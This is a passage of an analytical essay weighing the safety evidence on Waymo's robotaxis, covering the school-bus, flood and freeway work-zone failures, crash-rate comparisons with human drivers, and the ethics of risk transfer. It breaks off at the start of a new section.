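The Austin school district reported five incidents in November after Waymo had told it about the updates, though some of the cars may not yet have had the new software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses, and the company refused, according to a spokesperson quoted in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo responded to CBS by citing its overall record, including twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That record does not answer the district's complaint because, as in the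 example with 1,000 crashes, a fleet can have far fewer crashes in total and still be worse than people at one particular task.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo also made the more relevant claim that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman disagrees and says the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse, but he doesn't show his calculation. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered. Twenty illegal passes would be a rate of 0.2% if the cars had encountered 10,000 stopped buses, and 5% if they had encountered 400.

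The comparison with humans can be awkward, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) shows. On January 12, 2026, two months after the update, a school bus stopped on a wide street in Austin with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. A Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth vehicle went by, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them presumably with human drivers.

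The car did better than those five drivers until it got the wrong answer. NTSB's account does not include how many drivers stopped and stayed put, so it does not show that most drivers there broke the law. An attentive driver who obeys the law would clearly have prevented this failure, because the lights were flashing and the arms were out in daylight, but it is not obvious that the average driver on that street would have.

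This failure also had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The car had stopped correctly, then moved off because a human told it something false. An engineer could reasonably say that the November repair had worked, since the car was no longer trying to get out of the bus's way, but the result was the same for the children waiting to board. A repair usually removes one cause of a failure and leaves people exposed to any others.

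More incidents followed. NTSB learned of one on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another in Austin on March 25. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair date.

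This is strong evidence that the repair did not end the problem, but we can infer little from it about whether the repair helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the repair is much longer. In a hypothetical case with ten incidents in the two months before the repair and 15 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the repair, even though the rate had dropped from five a month to 1.5.

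Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. It is also weaker than a claim of no incidents, because a car is cited only if a camera or an officer catches the violation, and schools were closed for part of the summer.

### Flooded roads

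Waymo recalled cars that slowed for floodwater but did not stop. The recall began with a single event on April 20, 2026, involving an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit.

This failure looks like one a human would have prevented, because the car had already recognized the danger. A careful driver who thinks the water ahead may be too deep turns around or waits. An average driver might have made the same mistake, though, since people also drive into floodwater, and some drown.

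The weather and map restrictions that Waymo imposed the same day limited where its cars could go but did not change how they responded to floodwater. CBS News reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions applied only to faster roads, so they may not have covered floods on slower streets.

### Freeway work zones

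Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025. Over the following year its cars repeatedly drove into lanes that crews had closed. The dates below come from Waymo's recall report and from California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo then restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures. |
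| May 18 | In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| June 8 | Waymo decides to conduct a recall. |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updates its cars. Freeway service begins to resume on June 25. |
| November 5 | Three cars enter a closed work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. |
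| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from all its freeways. |

At least one of the cars in May had passengers. Elliot Slade told CBS News that he and his fiancée thought they were going to die when their car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights in San Francisco, with police chasing it.

Waymo gave two possible explanations for the May events, and both may apply. The cars may have failed to recognize the work zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases a sensible rule, such as keeping clear of a hazard or letting a bus get by, outweighed a more important one. Human drivers also weigh such rules, but most know without thinking that a row of cones matters more than a slightly awkward merge. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides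 on US freeways* (2026) reports that Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local television station that driverless cars remain safer than human drivers but often cannot understand context.

These events also show why failures of a shared program tend to come in groups. Waymo's cars run nearly the same software, so a closure that confuses one car may well confuse the others that arrive that night, whereas human drivers differ and the next one may not be confused. Seven cars made the mistake on one day in May and three on one day in November.

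The June update was meant to help Waymo's cars recognize work zones, give those zones more priority, and slow down if they might be in one. Waymo also arranged for remote workers to do more if a car entered a work zone. After the events in November, the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". It said the restriction would remain until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem, and that it would look for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. Koopman welcomed the order as firmer than regulators' earlier actions.

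Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume service. It also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order did not apply. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported on November 17 that the company would not say how long the suspension would last, and that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

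Waymo's statement about injuries is relevant, but it also means that crash statistics leave these events out. A car that enters a work zone without hitting the crew, or passes a school bus without hitting a child, adds nothing to the count of injury crashes. The fleet could keep an excellent record while repeating these failures, until one of them injures someone.

It is hard to tell from the public dates whether the June repair helped. Before it, work-zone failures occurred on three known days in about six months of freeway service, or about one day every two months. Between late June and November 5, a little over four months, they occurred on one known day. At the old rate, we would expect about two such days, and chance alone would produce one or none roughly a third of the time. Waymo was also driving on more freeways by then, having added Miami in May and Austin in September, which makes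 some improvement more likely. But there may have been other failures that are not publicly known.

With one bad day every two months, Waymo would have needed about six months without one to say with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. It could learn faster by testing its cars on many different staged lane closures on a track, with missing cones, knocked-over signs and dummies in place of workers.

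## Whether total harm has fallen

To find out whether Waymo's fleet has reduced total harm despite such failures, researchers compare its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Much of the dispute is about that estimate.

### Waymo's latest figures

The latest release, still current in late November 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The first three rows below show counts implied by the percentages and differences Waymo gives for the broadest categories. The other rows show some types of crash that caused injuries.

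| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
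| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

The figure for serious injuries depends on only three crashes. If crashes happen independently, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 crashes over that distance, so the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo takes injury severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" until it has the report.

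Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) gives a much larger count of 797 crashes in six months of federal reports. Companies have had to report even very minor contact, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where its cars drive. They keep only passenger vehicles. They also leave out freeways because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The results therefore provide no evidence about safety on freeways, where the work-zone failures happened.

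The researchers then count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's figures count its own cars' crashes over its own cars' miles, so the human rate should also be counted per vehicle. National statistics for 2022 show 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look much safer than they are.

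The next step adjusts for location. Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. If Waymo's cars do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the benchmark for their mix of streets is five. Waymo's actual benchmarks also differ widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

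Finally, the researchers raise the benchmark to account for crashes never reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would be 74% below it instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for particular cities, but the comparisons for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use it.

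### Peer review, insurance claims and an outside study

Waymo's method has passed peer review. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They worked for Waymo, so the company in effect paid for the study. According to Waymo, the study found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, almost the same as the latest figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, covering the first 7.1 million miles, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes. Since then, the distance has grown almost fortyfold and the result has hardly changed. Waymo also publishes its data and the federal report number of each crash, so outsiders can check the calculations.

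Insurance claims are another kind of evidence, and they partly reflect who was responsible, because people can claim against the insurer of a driver they blame for damage or an injury. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo on two comparisons. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo describes the second study as still under peer review.

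Employees of the two companies wrote both studies, so neither study is independent. But Swiss Re has a reason to get the answer right, since a reinsurer that underestimates a risk loses money.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by American car insurers. To deal with under-reporting, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these were crashes of Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below the human one. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% below the human rate, very close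 to Waymo's own figure.

Judging which crashes a person would have reported is subjective, but the researchers would need to have overlooked about 136 of them to reverse the result, because Waymo's cars would have had about 200 at the human rate. A bigger weakness is that the researchers still relied on Waymo for the mileage. Their paper is also a preprint that has not finished peer review.

The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. Waymo's analysis shows a much larger reduction in San Francisco, with 90% fewer injury crashes. The results differ partly because IIHS included crashes that only damaged property, and probably also because it used a human rate for the whole urban area, which is too low if Waymo's cars drove mostly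 in the densest districts.

Teoh and colleagues also help explain why rear-end collisions make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can do a lot to keep the cars from hitting other vehicles, but much less to keep other vehicles from hitting them.

### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

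Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Suppose that a fleet kills people at a constant average rate and that each death is independent of the others. Then:

chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−rate × n)

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n per mile, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no deaths over that distance would be less than 5%. The same rule gave the limit for California's 50,000 test miles.

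Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads at the time. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet's rate is no higher than that, the upper bound has to come down to 1.09:

n = 3 / (1.09 deaths per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

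A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive about 275 million miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), so they cover that distance in about 16 months.

The figure of 275 million assumes that nobody dies. If there is one death, the upper bound rises to the rate at which the chance of one death or none would be only 5%, so the fleet has to drive further to bring it down.

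| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the average number of deaths | Miles needed to show a rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of having none and passing the test at the first attempt. Measuring the rate precisely takes far more miles. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

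Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, argues that this focus on deaths is a mistake because a car that is good at avoiding minor crashes is probably also good at avoiding fatal ones. Injury crashes are so much more common that 5.4 million miles without one would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the car matches human drivers. A smaller objection is that Kalra and Paddock counted deaths rather than fatal crashes, although one crash can kill several people. At 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the required distance becomes 291 million miles.

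For human drivers, the rate of minor crashes is strong evidence about the rate of fatal ones, since speeding and drinking cause both. The link is less certain for a brittle machine. A car could avoid nearly every ordinary collision and still occasionally drive into deep water, which would barely affect its count of minor injuries. Waymo's record is somewhat reassuring, because its advantage over human drivers is larger for serious injuries than for injuries in general.

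### Deaths involving Waymo's cars

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports they studied, which ended in 2024. Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and that Waymo was not considered at fault in any of them. In two, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind, once in stationary traffic and once as it slowed to turn into a parking lot.

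The third happened in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. An SUV hit a man who was crossing the road and threw him into a Waymo car (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*). *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) adds that the Waymo was in the opposite lane.

Waymo's counting rules would put this crash on its record even though the SUV hit the man first. The rules count the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of impacts, and they include every Waymo car hit in traffic. The human benchmark works the same way. If a person had been driving the second car, the benchmark would have counted two vehicles in a fatal crash, one of them with a blameless driver. The latest figures exclude the death because it happened after June and Dallas is not one of the five areas they cover.

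Counting only crashes that involve contact with a Waymo can also work in the company's favour. In Denver on August 27, a driver hit the car in front and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no reason. Waymo said its car was giving way to a pedestrian, and the police cited the rear driver for following too closely. If the middle car had stopped a metre short of the Waymo, the crash would not have counted in the comparison, even if the Waymo's braking had caused it. The benchmark leaves out such crashes too, so the omission matters only if driverless cars cause more of them than people do.

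The deaths alone can establish little. If the two earlier fatal collisions fall within the 271.3 million miles, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by that distance, or about 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the national figure of 1.09. So this record does not rule out that Waymo's cars are in more fatal crashes than average. Counting only deaths for which Waymo was at fault would give none, and an upper bound of 1.1, but the human figure would then also have to exclude drivers who were not at fault, which would lower it.

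The national figure is a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, and because it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo's cars probably reduce deaths, but this is an inference from their much lower rate of serious injury.

### Newer cars, easier streets and bad weather

Critics cited by Infobae argue that Waymo compares new vehicles full of expensive sensors with a human average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works.

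The second Swiss Re study tested part of this by making a separate benchmark from cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than all cars. The newer cars therefore had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car, so newness matters, but it explains little of Waymo's advantage. Waymo also says that emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and that these are about a quarter of all crashes. Emergency braking would then reduce crashes by about 12% overall, and it would do little to explain the 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

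The distracted drivers do belong in a comparison of total harm, because robotaxis would replace them too.

The human benchmark comes from the same areas where Waymo's cars drive, so easy streets lower both rates. The comparison is therefore fair for those streets, even if Waymo picks easy ones by driving only on city roads it has already mapped. It doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere.

Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the data on human mileage are annual averages. People crash more often late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears. If they do a smaller share, the benchmark is too high and the advantage is smaller than it appears.

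Waymo's cars also have an advantage unrelated to driving, because they sometimes have nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, whether or not anyone was in the car, are also down by 82%.

Weather could also bias the comparison. Snow matters little because these cities get very little of it and neither side's data include it. But Waymo has suspended service during floods, while many people keep driving. Suppose that Waymo's cars avoid the 2% of human miles driven in the worst weather, and that people crash five times as often in those conditions. Leaving out those miles would lower the human benchmark from 3.77 to about 3.5 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 81%. Bad weather would have to be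 far more dangerous or far more common to explain the result. Weather is a stronger objection to a proposal to replace all human driving, because somebody would then have to make those trips or cancel them.

Total harm also depends on how much people travel. Some passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a train, and robotaxis drive extra miles between customers. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes, but the share of its miles that replace human driving is a more useful measure. Its injury-crash rate is about 18% of the human rate, so injury crashes fall overall if more than about 18% of its miles replace human-driven ones, assuming that the alternatives to driving carry no crash risk. A taxi service should easily meet that threshold, though the reduction will be smaller than 82% if many of its miles are new.

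So far the national effect is tiny. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's entire record is less than 0.01% of that.

### Software changes and shared failures

Waymo changes its software often, so most of the 271.3 million miles are evidence about versions that its cars no longer use. An update can also make a car worse, as happened with the school-bus fault of August 2025. Waymo replies that pooling data from several versions is normal in vehicle-safety research and that recent miles make up a large part of the total.

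Comparing Waymo's latest release with its release for the period to December 2025 gives an approximate record for the first half of 2026. The record is approximate because Waymo added Atlanta between the two releases.

| Period | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| January to June 2026 | 100.6 million | 0.61 | 0.32 |

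Injury crashes became slightly rarer and airbag crashes slightly more common, but chance could easily explain both changes. The implied number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three, although human drivers would have had about 20 more over the added distance. Missing police reports might explain part of that difference. Still, the software of early 2026 seems to have been about as safe on surface streets as earlier versions.

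How quickly Waymo could spot a bad update from its crash statistics depends on the kind of harm. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet has about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update doubled that rate, there would be about 21 crashes in four weeks instead of 11, which would rarely happen by chance. Serious-injury crashes have happened only about once every 90 million miles, or once every five months at that weekly mileage. A fault that doubled only the serious-injury rate could go unnoticed in the statistics for years, so engineers would have to find it by investigating individual crashes and near misses.

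Waymo's confidence intervals assume that crashes happen independently, but its cars share software, so one confusing scene can mislead many of them. FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, for example, reports that the company blamed a traffic light that looked heavily dimmed from the right-turn lane.

As an invented example, suppose a hidden fault appears on average once in 300 million miles and causes 30 serious-injury crashes before the company stops it. Over the long run, that would add 0.1 such crashes per million miles to Waymo's observed rate of 0.01. But a fleet would have a 40% chance of driving 271.3 million miles without the fault appearing, and its crash rate over those miles would then be about a tenth of its true long-run average. That average would still be about half the human benchmark of 0.21. To cancel the benefit, the fault would have to cause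 about 60 serious-injury crashes each time it appeared.

Driverless Future points out that shared software also makes repairs easier. A company can ground every car at once or correct the same defect in all of them, whereas nobody can retrain every human driver who makes a particular mistake. A run of 60 serious crashes from one fault therefore seems unlikely, as long as the company recognizes that the first few are related and reacts quickly. The repeated school-bus incidents raise some doubt about that. A fault that affected many cars within the same hour, as the San Francisco power cut did, would also leave little time to react.

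Koopman, also quoted by Infobae, complains that summary statistics can serve as publicity that plays down rare failures and embarrassing traffic jams. A low average is still good evidence that the fleet has prevented many injuries, though it is much weaker evidence about a rare fault that has not yet appeared.

### Other companies

This evidence does not show that driverless cars in general are safer than human drivers, because the other companies have not published enough data. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's vehicles and 10 involving Zoox's, but it could not calculate a crash rate for either company because it did not know how far their vehicles had driven.

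Whether Zoox has reduced crashes depends on its mileage, which is missing. The IIHS figures imply about four police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.3 for Waymo, so Zoox's ten crashes would match the human rate over 2.5 million miles and Waymo's rate over nearly 8 million. Mileage alone would not settle the question, because Zoox's crashes presumably happened with a supervisor in the car. All the crashes in the IIHS study without a human driver on board involved Waymo or Cruise.

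Cruise reported some of its mileage to California's regulators. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives about three-quarters of a million driverless miles in San Francisco, compared with about one million for Waymo at that time. That mileage is enough to compare minor crashes, but not serious ones. Even if Cruise had no serious-injury crashes over that distance, the upper bound on its rate would have been four per million miles, about 19 times the benchmark Waymo currently uses for human drivers.

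Tesla's safety record is even less clear, because its Bay Area service has a supervisor in the driver's seat. A fair comparison would need crash and mileage data for its cars without a supervisor on board, separated by city and road type.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which can be done without mileage data. This method can cover every company that files federal crash reports, but it cannot give a crash rate. If intersection collisions make up 40% of human drivers' crashes and only 10% of a company's, its cars may be very good at intersections, or they may be ordinary at intersections and have many more crashes of other kinds. Readers would need the number of miles driven to know which is true, and federal rules still do not require companies to report it.

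## Whether fewer victims can justify new ones

A driverless fleet can prevent hundreds of injuries and still injure a few people whom a human driver would have spared. The usual argument for allowing such a fleet has three premises:

1. The fleet lowers the total harm that people can expect.
2. No other available option lowers it more.
3. Governments should allow the option that lowers total harm most.

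A stronger version is that governments should require that option. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) starts from the principle that, other things being equal, we should reduce the risk of death and injury in crashes if we can keep all or most of the benefits of car travel. If driverless cars prove safer and cost about the same as ordinary ones, the paper argues, we may have to reconsider whether people should drive themselves and whether companies should sell them cars to drive. The argument depends heavily on other things being equal, and they may not be, because driverless cars may hurt different people than ordinary cars would have.

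### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, puts numbers on the argument. It compares a policy of letting people buy driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures the researchers modelled:

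| | Allow early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10% safer at first, 90% safer by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Time until they do 80% of all driving | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of this difference comes from the first self-driving cars. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that level, cars that are 10% safer and do 5% of the driving would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and do 80% of the driving would save about 27,000. In the model, waiting leads to more deaths mainly because it delays the point when much safer cars do most of the driving. Drivers take decades to replace their cars, and the researchers assumed that the software improves faster when more self-driving cars are on the road.

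Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives over the long term in all 500 modeled futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the finding that it also saved more lives over the short term in "nearly all conditions". But Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, state that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve. The user supplies those figures, so each future is a set of assumptions.

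Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that a small fleet could become very safe without mass deployment. That assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2017, because Waymo's advantage over human drivers was already about as large in its first few million miles as it is now. Later improvement may be hard to see because other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes. Still, even in the futures least favourable to early introduction, waiting was only about as good as introducing the cars early.

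Public reaction is a stronger reason for caution. Kalra said that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. She said the right threshold is probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The warning about a backlash proved partly right. General Motors closed Cruise about 14 months after the San Francisco dragging, but Waymo kept expanding.

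RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, when the report came out, and says this did not influence the report.

### The comparison with a medical trial

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, made a similar argument in The New York Times in December 2025. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he points out that researchers end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo. He thinks the results for driverless cars justify the same urgency.

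In May 2026 he and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter asking governments to remove "unwarranted regulatory barriers". According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026), the letter relied on the peer-reviewed comparison by Waymo's employees, which found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. The letter also asked for federal rules requiring every company to report comparable data.

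Schneier on Security also quotes a co-author of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, who uses drug trials to argue the opposite, writing that a trial would surely have stopped if a new drug had led to so many deaths. The comparison is poor as it stands. Patients die in most cancer trials, and researchers stop a trial early for harm when the treated patients do worse than the others, not simply because some die.

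Slotkin's comparison is better, but a trial has several safeguards that Waymo's record lacks. Researchers assign patients to the treatment or the placebo at random, whereas Waymo has to estimate what human drivers would have done. An independent committee usually reviews the interim results under rules written in advance. The drug stays the same during the trial, while Waymo keeps changing its software. Patients also agree to take part, but pedestrians near Waymo's cars have not.

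A successful trial also supports using a drug only for patients like those in the trial. A drug that works in adults may be dangerous for infants. Similarly, the results from surface streets are a good reason to expand to similar streets, but they are weak evidence about freeways.

### Whether another option would lower harm more

The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries on surface streets is strong, but cheap and pleasant robotaxis could also lead people to travel more. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, gives the example of cars that are 20% safer and increase total driving by 30%:

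0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

Crashes would rise by 4%. Extra travel is a serious objection to a slightly safer car like this one, but a weak objection to a car with Waymo's record.

The same is true of leaving a human at the wheel and adding automatic emergency braking. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine driverless cars with 10% fewer deaths than the average human-driven car, entirely because of their automatic emergency brakes. Each of these cars is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a human driving, but the brakes hide this because many of the older cars in the comparison don't have them. They call this a risk subsidy.

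Something like this may have happened with driver assistance. An analysis by Noah Goodall estimated that early users of one automation feature crashed 11% more often with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment for other differences. The cars' crash rate still compared well with the national average.

Waymo's own figures imply that emergency braking prevents about 12% of crashes. A driverless car only 10% safer than the average driver could therefore meet RAND's lower threshold and still be less safe than a human driver with emergency braking. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger than 12%. But emergency braking can go into every new car, while Waymo still does only a tiny share of American driving, so the braking systems would probably prevent far more crashes over the next few years.

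Zipper, a researcher at the MIT Mobility Initiative, considers other measures cheaper and better proven, including devices that stop drivers from speeding, smaller SUVs, traffic cameras, protected bike lanes and more buses. He notes that Helsinki and Oslo, which have no robotaxis, have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death.

These measures are a good reason not to spend a road-safety budget on robotaxis, but a weaker reason to ban privately funded ones, since a city can install cameras and allow Waymo too. Zipper accepts that governments can do both, but worries that politicians will use driverless cars as an excuse to put off unpopular changes. If they did, the harm from the delay would count toward the total.

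### When road workers' risk triples

A smaller operating domain is the alternative most likely to be better than full deployment. Suppose a million people, 10,000 of them road workers, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being injured on the road in a given year. With human drivers, there are 1,000 injuries a year, including ten to road workers. When a driverless fleet replaces all the human drivers, total injuries fall to 180 a year, including 30 to road workers because the cars handle work zones badly.

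A road worker's risk triples to 3 in 1,000, while everyone else's falls by about 85%, to roughly 0.15 in 1,000. Koopman and Widen call this kind of change "risk transfer" because it lowers risk overall but raises it for an identifiable group. They name road workers as one group it could affect.

Now suppose the city can keep the driverless cars out of work zones, or off freeways altogether. To keep the example simple, workers are injured only in freeway work zones, and nobody else is injured there. On freeways, other people suffer 200 injuries a year with human drivers and 30 with driverless cars.

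| Who drives | Workers injured | Others injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans everywhere | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Driverless cars except in work zones | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Driverless cars except on freeways | 10 | 320 | 330 |

Keeping the cars out of work zones is clearly best, because it results in the least total harm and leaves nobody worse off than with human drivers. Someone who cares only about total harm should therefore reject unrestricted deployment, since the premise that no other option lowers harm more is false.

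A car that cannot recognize work zones cannot reliably avoid them. Waymo could use reports of planned closures, but crews also close lanes at short notice. If the city can only exclude the cars from whole freeways, doing so prevents 20 injuries to workers but causes 170 to other people. The city then has to decide whether the total number of injuries should determine its choice.

Nobody has shown that Waymo has transferred risk in this way. Its figures show large drops in injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, but they do not list road workers separately.

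### Doing harm and allowing it

Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. In a case made famous by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person and transplanting the organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do this, even though four more people would live. Reducing the number of deaths is therefore not always enough to make an action permissible.

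For cars, the objection is that Waymo causes the injuries in its crashes, whereas a company that stays out of the market only allows human drivers to cause theirs. How strong this objection is depends on whose action we are judging. Only the company goes from injuring nobody to injuring somebody. A man who takes a robotaxi instead of driving replaces a larger risk of hurting someone with a smaller one, and a regulator, which licenses both human drivers and robotaxis, allows harm whichever it chooses.

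Another difference is that the surgeon needs the healthy person's death to save the others, while a robotaxi service would be better if it injured no one. Most people accept ambulances and vaccines even though they occasionally kill someone, so causing some deaths does not rule out a beneficial activity. But because the company causes injuries, it has a special responsibility to the people its cars injure that a bystander who merely failed to help would not have.

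### Whether harms to different people add up

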